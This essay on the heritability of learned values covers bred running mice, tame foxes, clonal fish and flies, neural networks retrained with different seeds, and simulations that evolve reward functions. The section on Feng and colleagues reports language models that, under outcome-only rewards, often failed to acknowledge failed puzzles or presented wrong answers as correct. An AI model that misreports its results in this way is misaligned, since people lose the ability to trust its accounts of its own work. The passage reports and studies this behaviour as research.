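The mice's physical capacity did change. According to Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice*, the selected mice are smaller and leaner, with larger hearts, different muscles and tendons, and more endurance on a treadmill. They also differ from controls in how they build nests and how anxious they seem in a standard maze, so any comparison between the two groups involves many traits at once. Still, Rhodes, Gammie and Garland (2005), in *Neurobiology of Mice Selected for High Voluntary Wheel-running Activity*, concluded that the major changes were in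 the brain and not in the capacity for exercise.

Much of the evidence for this comes from drugs that act on dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, learning and movement. Cocaine and Ritalin slow the removal of dopamine from the gaps between nerve cells. Both made selected females run less, but control females ran as much as before or more. Rhodes et al. (2003) inferred from such tests that D1-like receptors, one family of dopamine receptors, work less well in the selected mice. Drugs that act on serotonin or on the brain's opiate receptors had similar effects in both groups. But because dopamine also helps control movement, a drug may change how much mice run without changing how rewarding they find it.

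UW–Madison's *Brain study shows some animals crave exercise* reports that mice kept from their usual wheel running had more activity in 16 of 25 brain regions than mice that were free to run. Some of these regions were extremely active in the selectively bred mice. The regions included parts of the brain that respond to food and drugs, which suggests craving, but the mice might simply have been agitated because they couldn't do what they usually did.

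### Will they work for a run?

A more direct way to test whether running is rewarding is to see whether an animal will do something else for the chance to run. Belke and Garland (2007), in *A Brief Opportunity to Run Does Not Function as a Reinforcer*, locked the wheels of 32 female mice and gave them a lever that released the brake. They expected the selected mice to be keener to run than the controls. But when a press gave 90 seconds of running, almost all the controls earned all 20 runs in a session, and few of the selected mice did. When a press gave 30 minutes, almost all the mice in both groups earned all 20.

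The selected mice could evidently learn to use the lever, so a general learning deficit is a poor explanation for their failure with short runs. Selection may still have affected learning in other ways, since Rhodes and colleagues reported impaired learning after chronic running. Belke and Garland suggest that selection had lowered the reward value of short runs. This makes sense because the researchers chose parents by counting wheel revolutions over whole days, so a mouse that enjoyed a short run and then lost interest would rarely have been chosen to breed.

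The lever test shows that selection changed what the mice would work for, but not that the selected mice enjoyed long runs more than the controls did. In the 30-minute condition, each run required only one press, and both groups earned nearly the maximum. The groups might have differed if each run had required more presses.

Thompson, Kolb and Garland (2018), in *High-runner mice have reduced incentive salience for a sweet-taste reward*, offered mice sweet drinks as an alternative to the wheel. With a wheel in the cage, three commercial sweeteners increased drinking less in selected mice than in controls, but this difference disappeared without a wheel. The selected mice apparently still liked sweetness but preferred the wheel. Running didn't leave them less time to drink, because they spent about as many minutes a day on the wheel as the controls did.

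The result is not entirely consistent. Pure saccharin increased drinking in both groups, and at the higher sugar concentration the selected mice tended to drink more than the controls. The tests with and without wheels also used mice from different generations. Still, together with the lever experiment, the result is fairly good evidence that breeding for a behavior changed the animals' rewards as well as their bodies.

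Whitehead and colleagues note that the selected mice are also more active than controls in cages without a wheel. Their drive therefore seems to be a more general one that a wheel happens to satisfy, and it is less likely that breeding gave them an inborn idea of a wheel. Under the innate-reward account, this is how genes would influence a preference for something that did not exist when the genes evolved. But running is a simple bodily activity, so a genetic influence on it is little evidence about whether genes could specify something more abstract.

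The mice also show that similar drives can have different genetic sources. Hillis and colleagues compared DNA from the selected and control lines at generations 22 and 61. They found 258 regions of the genome that distinguished the two groups at generation 22 and 11 at generation 61, with almost no overlap among the strongest. Earlier work had found that partly different genetic changes produced the high running in the four selected lines. If a simple drive has no fixed set of genes behind it even after strong selection in a laboratory, a fixed set for devotion or conservatism in people would be surprising.

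### Foxes bred for tameness

In 1959, the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding farmed silver foxes for their behavior toward people. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* describes how the breeders in Novosibirsk first removed fearful and aggressive animals and then selected for friendliness. The foxes changed too quickly during the first ten generations to have depended on new mutations. Today's tame foxes seek out human contact and play with people much as puppies do.

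Selecting foxes for tameness reduced their fear. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* summarizes tests of foxes from a line selected for tameness for more than 30 generations. They were more willing than ordinary farmed foxes to eat near a person and to take food from a hand. They also had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, both before and after they were caught and restrained. Crosses between the two groups fell in between, as many small additive genetic effects would produce. The samples were small, with 12 to 19 selected foxes and 9 or 10 ordinary ones.

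It is harder to say whether selection also made people more rewarding to the foxes. The tame foxes' eagerness for human contact suggests that it did, since a fox that had only lost its fear might ignore people. But ordinary foxes may have the same interest in company and be too frightened to act on it. Less fearful cubs would also spend more time near people and have more chances to learn that people bring food and play. An experiment could help separate these possibilities by raising both kinds of fox in the same way and measuring how often they press a lever that opens a door to a familiar person.

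"Tameness" covers several traits. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* lists definitions that include less fear, less aggression, a weaker response to stress in general, and poorer hearing and eyesight, which would make an animal notice fewer threats. The fox evidence shows no sign of a change in strength or stamina like that of the running mice. Some tame foxes developed unusual physical features, but *Fear and Foxes* calls the evidence for a common set of bodily changes in domesticated animals problematic.

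The speed of the change is also less impressive given that Belyaev started with foxes from Canadian farm stock, which breeders had already selected for docility for more than 50 generations, according to *Being a Dog*. The tame foxes form a single closed population, so chance effects of breeding are harder to rule out than in the mouse experiment, which used four replicate lines.

### Identical mice in one enclosure

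Unlike the breeding experiments, a 2013 study by Freund and colleagues used almost genetically identical animals to find out how far they would diverge. The researchers put 40 inbred female mice, all four weeks old, into a large enclosure with several levels, connecting tubes and nest boxes. Each mouse carried a chip under its skin, and 20 antennas recorded its position for three months. The paper appears with annotations in Science in the Classroom's *New neurons stand out from the crowd*.

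The researchers measured how evenly each mouse spread its time over the enclosure. If *pᵢ* is the share of time a mouse spends near antenna *i*, its roaming entropy is

−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

With natural logarithms, the score is 0 for a mouse that never leaves one antenna, 1.6 for one that divides its time equally among five, and 3.0 for one that divides it equally among all 20. A mouse that runs back and forth in one corner all night has a low score however far it runs.

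By the end, the variance between mice was 22 times as large as in the first period. That number exaggerates the divergence, because the researchers added up each mouse's scores over four periods. Even if each mouse had scored the same in every period, the differences between their totals would have quadrupled and the variance would have grown 16-fold. But the early differences did not significantly predict how the mice diverged later. *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice* also reports a repeat with 38 mice, in which the researchers averaged the scores for each three-week block separately, and the differences between mice still grew. Some mice kept roaming widely, while others gradually settled into fewer places.

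In the original experiment, mice that had roamed more widely tended to have more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. The correlation was 0.46, so roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons. Exploring may have encouraged neurons to grow, or mice with more new neurons may have explored more.

Forty mice in one enclosure have somewhat different surroundings, because each mouse's surroundings include the other 39. *Social interactions impact on the dopaminergic system and drive individuality* reports a similar divergence in another shared habitat and links social life to changes in the dopamine system. If social experience can alter that system, two animals with the same genes may come to respond differently to reward even if their brains were alike at birth.

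### Clonal fish

The Amazon molly, a small freshwater fish, allows a stricter experiment. The species is all female, and its young are natural clones that need no care, so researchers can separate them at birth. In *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions* (2017), Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf raised some newborns alone in standard compartments and kept others in groups of four for 7 or 28 days before separating them. When the fish were seven weeks old, the researchers put each of the 94 into an unfamiliar tank four times and measured how far it swam.

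Lasting differences between individuals accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in swimming, even among fish that had never lived with others. The fish were clones, so heritability within the group was zero and none of this variation came from inherited genetic differences. Living with others made no detectable difference to how much the fish varied, which suggests that animals don't need different social roles to become different from one another. Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported that they had assigned body sizes to the wrong fish. With the correct sizes, smaller fish were slightly more active, but the main results stood.

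Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, looked for the age at which such differences begin. They moved 26 newborns into identical tanks and photographed each fish every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for ten weeks. On the first day, differences between individuals already accounted for 65 percent of the variation in hourly swimming speed. Fish that swam fast in the first week still tended to swim fast in the tenth, and the gaps between fish widened as they grew. Neither body size nor the identity of the mother explained the differences.

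This points to causes before birth, such as chance in development or unequal supplies of hormones in the egg, although the fish could have had different experiences in the few hours before the move. In the mice, early differences mattered little later on. The contrast may come from the housing as much as from the species, because a mouse among tunnels and companions has many more experiences that could change its habits than a fish alone in a bare tank.

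Scherer, Ehlman and colleagues (2023), in *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments*, followed 34 clones for 280 days and found that they also differed consistently in how long they fed when young. Those that fed longer grew larger, and larger fish had larger offspring. Perhaps food was more rewarding to some of them, but a fish might also feed longer because it eats slowly or swims around less.

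### Chance wiring in flies

The fish experiments did not identify what inside the animal causes the differences. In fruit flies, researchers have traced one such difference to the wiring of the brain, and *What makes each of us unique?* describes this work as the first causal demonstration of its kind. The flies walked back and forth between two black stripes they could not reach. Some took a nearly straight path and others wandered widely, and each fly kept its style when tested again days later.

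A fly's walking style depended on a group of 22 to 68 visual neurons. As the brain develops, a partly random process determines which of two areas each neuron connects to. Between 6 and 23 of them connect to the medulla, often with unequal numbers on the left and right. The more unequal the two sides were, the straighter the fly walked, and this correlation accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in path width. When the researchers silenced the neurons, the correlation disappeared. When they covered one eye of flies that wandered, making their vision lopsided, the flies walked straighter.

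Breeding had no such effect. The offspring of the three straightest-walking pairs walked no straighter than those of the three pairs that wandered most. The test was small and covered only one generation, so it could have missed a slight genetic influence. But it shows how a trait can be stable throughout an animal's life and have a physical basis in its brain, yet be barely heritable, if at all.

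These neurons process vision, not reward, so the fly experiments leave open whether chance also makes the reward functions of identical twins differ.

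## Artificial networks trained again with a different random seed

Researchers know an artificial network's reward function exactly, because they wrote it, and they can retrain the network from scratch as many times as their budget allows. They can therefore measure how much learners with the same reward function differ.

A network's weights are numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly after each batch of shuffled data. The random seed determines the starting weights and how the data is shuffled. When researchers change only the seed, the architecture (the layout of units and connections), training rule, reward and data stay the same.

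In reinforcement learning, the seed also changes what the learner experiences. The learner chooses some actions at random, so learners with different seeds soon act differently and then get different observations and rewards. Developers first pretrain language models to predict the next word in a large body of text, scoring them on how accurately they predict it, and often add reinforcement learning later.

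### How far the networks resemble twins

Two runs that differ only in their seed are a little like identical twins. The architecture, the reward and the training rule correspond roughly to genes, because they are in place before any learning. The data correspond to experience, and the seed to chance in development. Twin studies cannot separate developmental chance from experience, but researchers can vary a network's seed and data independently.

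A percentage measured in networks doesn't carry over to people. Copies of a network are often trained on the same data in a different order. No human twins have such similar experiences, so the networks may differ less than twins would. But a network's starting weights are mostly random, while genes give a newborn working circuits for functions such as breathing and sucking. Chance affects a network's starting point more, which could make the networks differ more than twins.

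*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) uses "MZ twins" for models that share a whole pretraining run. The refusal patterns of these models correlated at 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models pretrained with different seeds. Because the "twins" share everything learned in pretraining, they are more like copies of one adult than like twins at birth.

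### Equal test scores, different behavior

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy ranged only from 83.6 to 84.8 percent on the usual test, but from 0 to 66.2 percent on new pairs in which the second sentence swapped the first's subject and object. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". A network that merely checks whether both sentences contain the same words would get such pairs wrong, but could still score well on the usual test.

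D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in several kinds of machine learning. Their term "underspecification" means that the data and the score don't determine a single solution. Many solutions do equally well in training and on ordinary tests but behave differently on new kinds of input.

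Networks can also differ internally. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) changed only the starting weights of image-recognition networks. The networks classified images about equally well but represented them quite differently in their middle and higher layers. This fits Turner's claim that nobody can predict where a learned concept will end up. But in *Visual perception of liquids*, 100 networks with different starting weights and training sequences converged on very similar activity, and their first layers were almost identical. The first layer is the one closest to the image, and Turner likewise exempts the senses from his argument.

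Hidden differences can affect what a network learns later. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small networks on geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the networks a map or coordinates. At the end of pretraining, the networks' errors were all within 5 percent of one another. Yang and Park then trained each network to calculate angles between lines joining cities, using examples in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. On questions that combined cities from both regions, the networks' best accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 percent.

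The result depended on the combination of starting weights and data order, not on either alone, as with the two multiplied reward weights in the invented population. Yang and Park took ten runs and combined the starting weights of each with the data orders of the others. A run's original performance did not predict how well its starting weights would do with another data order, or its data order with other starting weights. Twins could similarly seem alike for years and then respond differently to something new, though a geometry exercise is only a loose parallel.

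### One reward, different preferences

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes the experiment closest to the question of learned values. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a yellow line in a small maze, with a reward of 10 for reaching the line and nothing for anything else. Only the seed differed between runs, though it also changed the training mazes. They then removed the yellow line, put two new objects in the maze and recorded which one each agent reached first.

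Most agents strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, which suggests that they had learned to seek a color and not a shape. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred it, while others still went for the gem. This seems to be because the agents received red and green light separately. A screen makes yellow by combining the two, so the agents could find the original goal by looking for either. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line, the agents divided roughly evenly between the two, and many had no strong preference.

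Seeking red and seeking green had earned the same reward during training, much as the hypothetical twins find similar satisfactions in a church and in a political movement. But some of these "preferences" may be failures of recognition, because an agent that looks only for green may not detect a red line it passes.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent both strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and navigated efficiently. With only ten or twenty agents, they would probably have missed this rare preference.

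### Knowledge and stereotypes in language models

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released the results of 50 pretraining runs, ten seeds for each of five model sizes. The largest models had 410 million weights, which is small by current standards. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except in two of the ten largest models, whose training became unstable.

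Models with similar accuracy still gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between models with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If questions have four equally popular answers, so that two models agree 25 percent of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means that they agree on 62.5 percent of questions. Two models with the same score can therefore disagree on more than a third of the test.

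In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the ten largest of these models for stereotypes. They recorded how often each model gave a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in a pair, such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" rather than the same sentence with "diligent". The standard deviation across seeds was 1.21 percentage points on one test and 0.84 on another, so the models had much the same overall tendency toward stereotypes. On the first test, the highest and lowest overall scores were 3.94 points apart, but for stereotypes about physical appearance they were 19.44 points apart.

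Much of that larger spread could be chance, because some categories have fewer than 100 sentence pairs. If ten models chose at random on 70 pairs, their scores would typically span about 18 points. Van der Wal and colleagues also found that measures of gender bias varied widely between seeds, which they attributed more to unreliable tests than to real differences between models.

Larger models may differ less from seed to seed. According to *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), larger models trained with different seeds become more alike again late in pretraining, while smaller ones do not. But *PolyPythias* and most other studies with many seeds use small models because each run is expensive.

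### A behavior the reward ignored

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models acknowledge their mistakes on puzzles that require combining four numbers to reach a target. The main experiment started with a model that had already learned from examples to report when its answer had failed. Feng and colleagues then trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for solving the puzzle. They repeated this with different seeds and other models.

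| Training runs | Puzzles solved | Failures acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| 20 runs of OLMo-2-1B | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| 8 runs of Qwen2.5-32B | 30–62% | 6–63% |
| 6 runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B with the same seed but different rounding | 33–46% | 19–85% |

In the first group, the standard deviation for acknowledging failure was 3.9 times as large as for solving puzzles. When a model did not acknowledge a failure, it either ended without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. The 32-billion-weight model also varied more in skill, and its instruction to report failures was in the prompt.

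The runs in the last row used the same seed and data order and differed only in how the computer divided up its arithmetic, which slightly changes the rounding. These small rounding differences grew during training until one model acknowledged less than a fifth of its failures and another more than four-fifths. When Feng and colleagues repeated a run with identical arithmetic, they got exactly the same model all five times.

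Chance also mattered after training had begun. Feng and colleagues saved a model halfway through training and resumed training from that point ten times with different random choices. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the share of failures that the ten resulting models acknowledged ranged from 11 to 88 percent. The spread was usually much smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

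One experiment suggests that some behaviors vary so much because no rule in the training examples determines when they should occur. The phrase "Thanks for the question" appeared in the examples without such a rule. After reinforcement learning, some models never used it and others used it 90 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues then added a rule, so that the phrase appeared after one marker in the prompt but not after another. At the end of training, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly.

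On the innate-reward account, a similar principle might apply to people. Identical twins should be most alike in values that regularly affect how much reward they get, and chance should matter more for values that have little effect on reward. A devout person who loves singing has that preference reinforced every Sunday, but an opinion about federal housing may never bring any reward. However, the brain's reward function probably covers far more than success at a puzzle, and nobody knows which values depend mostly on chance.

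### A twin study for networks

Researchers could measure the influence of reward on learned preferences with a twin study of networks. They would choose several reward settings, train several networks with different seeds under each one, and measure the same learned preference in every network. All the networks would have the same architecture and data. The share of variation due to reward would then be

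share due to reward = variance between settings/(variance between settings + variance between seeds)

If the variance between reward settings is 3 and the variance between seeds within a setting is 1, the setting accounts for 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75 of the total variance. Two networks with the same reward setting would correlate at 0.75, just as the correlation between identical twins reared apart equals heritability. As with the number of arms, the share is zero if every network has the same reward, even though reward still shapes what they all learn.

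The averages for different reward settings will vary a little even if reward has no effect, because each average comes from only a few runs. With a seed variance of 1 and four runs per setting, chance alone gives the averages a variance of 0.25. If the averages have a variance of 3.25, researchers should therefore subtract 0.25 before calculating the share of variance due to reward.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, in effect ran a very small version of this study. They trained a language model to write out its reasoning and then decide when to speak up in a group conversation. One reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. The other added a bonus of up to 30 percent when a correct decision depended on the written reasoning. They tested this dependence by cutting off the reasoning halfway or replacing it with filler text, then comparing how often each change altered the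 decision.

The three runs without the bonus scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110 for dependence, an average of 0.029. The three runs with it scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063, an average of 0.084. The higher average with the bonus could be due to chance, because the variance between the two averages is 0.00155 and differences between seeds alone would produce about 0.00148. Subtracting this chance variance reduces the estimated share of variance due to reward from 26 percent to less than 2 percent. With only two settings and three seeds each, the true share could be almost anything.

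The same calculation can estimate the effect of training data. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained language models on survey answers typical of Democrats, of Republicans, or of both, in 11 proportions. Depending on the mixture, one model agreed with the Democratic answer in 0 to 99 percent of the cases where it sided with either party. The standard deviation across three seeds was only about 4 percentage points. If the 11 scores were evenly spaced from 0 to 1, their variance would be 0.10, compared with about 0.0018 between seeds. The data would then account for 98 percent of the variation.

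That share depends on the choice of mixtures, just as heritability depends on how much homes differ. If the mixtures had produced scores only between 0.45 and 0.55, the data would have accounted for about 36 percent. When Liu and colleagues listed the answer options in reverse order, the effect of the mixture on the models' apparent politics usually reversed too, which suggests that the models had partly learned to choose particular option numbers rather than political values.

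A fuller design would vary both reward and data, as if researchers could choose the homes in which twins grew up. They could give networks the same reward but different data, then see whether the networks come to prefer the same object or different objects that bring similar reward. They could also give networks different rewards and the same data. If small changes in reward reliably changed preferences, this would show that heritable differences in reward could in principle make learned values heritable, but not that this happens in people.

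### Testing a single trained model

Developers usually train a large model once and then give everyone copies of it. Tests of that model are informative about the copies, because the copies have the same weights. The tests are much less informative about what would happen if the developer trained the model again, or about whether a particular reward caused a particular behavior.

The range in Feng and colleagues' first 20 runs suggests a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points for acknowledging failure. If researchers trained one model with each of two equally good rewards, the two models would often differ by 24 points or more. They would need about 23 runs with each reward to bring the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages down to 5 points.

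Averages across seeds can also mislead. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), networks learned to add numbers and were then tested on longer sums than those in their training data. At many network sizes, some runs did well and others did badly, with few in between, so the average described hardly any of them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes similar all-or-nothing results for language models, with larger models more likely to succeed.

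The direction of an effect is often more stable across seeds than its size. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that further training made models more harmful in every case it examined, but one model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), training a model to answer in a certain style increased stereotyped answers by 0.57 to 1.24 percentage points across three seeds, although the two smaller increases could be due to chance.

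Some effects are large enough to show up clearly in one run, but researchers can know this only if they have repeated the training at least a few times. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) repeated one of its training procedures five times and found that results varied little compared with the effects it reports, which were typically differences of 0.3 to 0.6 in the rate of a behavior. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a study of broad misbehavior after narrow training, trained each model with two seeds and counted an effect as consistent only if it was significant in both. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found that a reasoning bias was strong with some seeds and almost absent with others, but averaging over three seeds recovered the pattern in the original model.

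Developers can also make training more consistent. Feng and colleagues added a penalty that kept the model close to its earlier behavior whenever it failed a puzzle. Models from different runs then differed much less in how often they acknowledged failure. With the penalty, the smaller models solved fewer puzzles and a larger one solved slightly more. For simulated robots, *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a change in how training controls random exploration. The change reduced the differences between runs by up to a hundredfold, and the robots performed about as well as before. However, a method that makes runs more alike could also lead them all to the same errors.

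## Simulations that search for the best reward function

Researchers chose the rewards in most of these network experiments. On the innate-reward account, natural selection shaped the human reward function, because animals with some reward functions left more descendants than others. Computer scientists imitate this process with one search inside another. In the inner search, a learner starts life knowing little, collects reward and changes its behavior. The outer search scores the learner's whole life by a separate standard, called fitness, and keeps the reward functions that led to the highest scores.

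Nolfi and Floreano (1999) point out in *Learning and Evolution* that evolution gets a single number for each life, the number of offspring, while a learner constantly gets feedback through its senses. That feedback rarely shows directly how to leave more offspring, but a reward function can turn some of it into a signal that the animal can learn from.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave this idea an exact form. Take a particular learner, a set of possible reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness function *F*. Give the learner a reward function *R*, put it in an environment drawn at random, and let it live out its life. If *h* is the full record of that life, the optimal reward function is

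R* = the *R* that maximizes the average of F(*h*) over environments

The learner learns only from *R* and never receives *F*. The optimal reward problem is to find the *R* that makes this particular learner perform best as measured by *F*.

The best *R* can differ from *F*. Suppose an animal lives for 20 steps, its fitness is the number of times it mates, and random behavior leads to mating with a 1 percent chance per step. If the animal behaves at random and finds only mating rewarding, the chance that it never receives a reward, and so learns nothing, is 0.99²⁰, or 82 percent. If random behavior leads to eating with a 25 percent chance per step, the chance that it never eats is only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, so an animal that finds eating rewarding will almost certainly get something to learn from.

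Rewarding eating improves fitness only if eating helps the animal mate, and its advantage over rewarding mating depends on how long the animal lives. Suppose that some animals are rewarded for eating and others for mating, that both learn to feed themselves well as soon as they get their first reward, and that a well-fed animal has a 5 percent chance of mating per step. If they live for 20 steps, the animals rewarded for eating mate 0.84 times on average, and those rewarded for mating 0.27 times. If they live for 2,000 steps, the averages are 100 and 96, because the animals rewarded for mating have time to get a first reward and learn to feed themselves well.

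An indirect reward can also distract a learner from what matters for fitness. In *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure*, Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) let simulated agents decide when to reproduce and rewarded them according to their energy. The agents learned to mate less, so learning worked against evolution. Adding a separate reward for mating, which the researchers compare to an orgasm, solved the problem.

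### Learners with inherited goals

David Ackley and Michael Littman built an influential simulation of learning and evolution in 1991. Their agents lived in a grid world with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid and trees to hide in. Each agent had two small neural networks. An action network chose its movements and could change through learning during the agent's life. An evaluation network rated how good the current situation was, and its weights were inherited and fixed. The agent became more likely to repeat a move in similar situations if the rating rose afterward, and less likely if it fell.

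Singh and colleagues note that these agents inherited something closer to a secondary reward than a primary one, because the evaluation network rated whole situations, including the sight of distant food. An agent could therefore be born liking the sight of plants, whereas an animal with only a primary reward for eating would have to learn to like it.

Ackley and Littman reported that populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, but gave no statistical tests. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026), in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the simulation and ran each version 4,000 times, for up to 2,000 steps. They also tried agents that used short lists of adjustable rules instead of neural networks. The table shows how many steps populations survived on average.

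| | Neural networks | Lists of rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution only | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | not tested |

Agents that moved at random survived for 864 steps, longer than neural agents with evolution alone. Evolution alone may have done poorly because the 2,000-step runs covered too few generations, since an agent that never eats takes about 333 moves to use up a full store of energy. The design of the learner also made a large difference, as rule-based agents that only learned outlasted neural agents that both learned and evolved.

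Learning also helped the neural agents when they inherited nothing, even though their goals were then presumably random. Perhaps an agent that keeps changing its behavior is less likely to lose health by walking into the same wall repeatedly. The simulation is therefore better evidence that learning helps than that evolution found good goals for learning.

### Hunger, thirst and boxes

Singh and colleagues tested thousands of reward functions. In their "hungry-thirsty" experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions vary from one life to the next. Each step on which the agent is not hungry adds 1 to its fitness, but eating relieves hunger for only one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, thirst has a 10 percent chance of returning at each step.

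The agent learned by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of the future reward from each action in each situation. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which differed in the rewards they gave for the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent spends nearly all its time hungry, so the top row matters most. Being thirsty as well lowers its reward by a further 0.04 per step. This is an innate dislike of thirst, although thirst is not part of the fitness measure. The dislike is useful because in every environment the agent has to drink before it can eat. The agent still has to learn where the water is, since that changes from life to life.

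Many reward functions beat the best one based only on hunger. All of these included a penalty for being thirsty while hungry, but only penalties in a narrow range around 0.04 gave good results. With some other reward functions, agents avoided thirst much more of the time but ate too little.

The second experiment produced something like curiosity. The agent lived with two boxes, and a closed box always held food. When the agent opened a box, it had one step to eat before the food escaped. In one version, however, food was missing for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did then could raise its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty when a box was half-open (−0.01) than it usually received (−0.05). Agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the foodless period and began eating efficiently as soon as food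 appeared, while agents rewarded only according to hunger had to start learning at that point.

These experiments show how an innate reward can favor an activity with no immediate benefit, such as play, but they are very simple. The researchers chose the features that a reward could depend on, such as thirst or an open box, so the search only had to find the right numbers. Evolution would also have had to produce a circuit that detects those features.

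### Rewards for a limited learner

The hungry-thirsty experiment shows how much the best reward depends on the learner. The simplest fitness-based reward gave a positive amount for not being hungry and zero otherwise, and it did very badly. A reward based on the same distinction, but which could give a negative amount for being hungry, did much better. Subtracting the same amount from every reward does not change which behavior earns the most over an endless life, but Singh and colleagues suggest that it changes exploration. The agent starts out expecting about zero from every action, so if its usual reward is negative, untried actions look better than the ones it has been taking.

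Sorg, Singh and Lewis argue more generally in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a well-designed reward can make up for an agent's limitations. If only food is rewarding, an agent that plans three steps ahead and is five steps from food has no reason to choose any particular direction, because every plan it considers is worth zero. A small reward for going somewhere new would bring it close enough to include the food in its plans. An agent that could plan ten steps ahead would not need this extra reward and might waste time pursuing it.

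Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) conclude in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that a designer can benefit from giving a limited agent goals that differ from the designer's own. They developed a method that adjusts the reward during the agent's life, because trying every reward function soon becomes impractical. Even one life for each of the 3,240 reward functions in the hungry-thirsty experiment would take 243 million steps, and the researchers had to average over many lives.

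### Learning the reward from many lives

Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, replaced exhaustive search with a neural network that produces the reward. Each new agent started its life with random behavior and learned only from this network's output. Because every learning step follows a formula, the researchers could calculate how a small change in the reward would have altered the agent's later success at the task. They used this to adjust the network, and the reward improved over many lives.

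In one test, an agent had 200 attempts to find an invisible goal, which stayed in the same place during the agent's life but moved between lives. The network learned to reward visits to new places until the agent found the goal, and then to reward going straight back to it. Standard hand-designed curiosity rewards tended to keep the agent exploring after it had found the goal.

Another test used three objects. Object B was always bad, while the values of A and C varied from life to life. The learned reward steered agents away from B and got them to try both A and C before settling on the better one. When A and C swapped values every 250 attempts, the network began to penalize the current favorite a few attempts before the swap, which made the agent less fixed in its choice and helped it adapt faster.

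The reward network had an advantage that a simple innate drive would not have. It received the agent's entire history and could remember which object had given the most reward, whereas the agent could not carry this information from one attempt to the next. Part of the learning therefore took place inside the reward function. Without access to the history, the rewards did much worse. The results show that a reward system with a good memory can produce well-timed curiosity, but they are weaker evidence about fixed reward circuits.

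### Inheriting goals or inheriting behavior

An outer search can also set a network's starting connections instead of its rewards, so that the learner starts out able to do something or ready to learn it quickly. *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (2025) describes evolution as a process that optimizes a network's initial state for later learning. This approach is closer to the genetic-content account, although the content in such simulations is usually a skill rather than a value.

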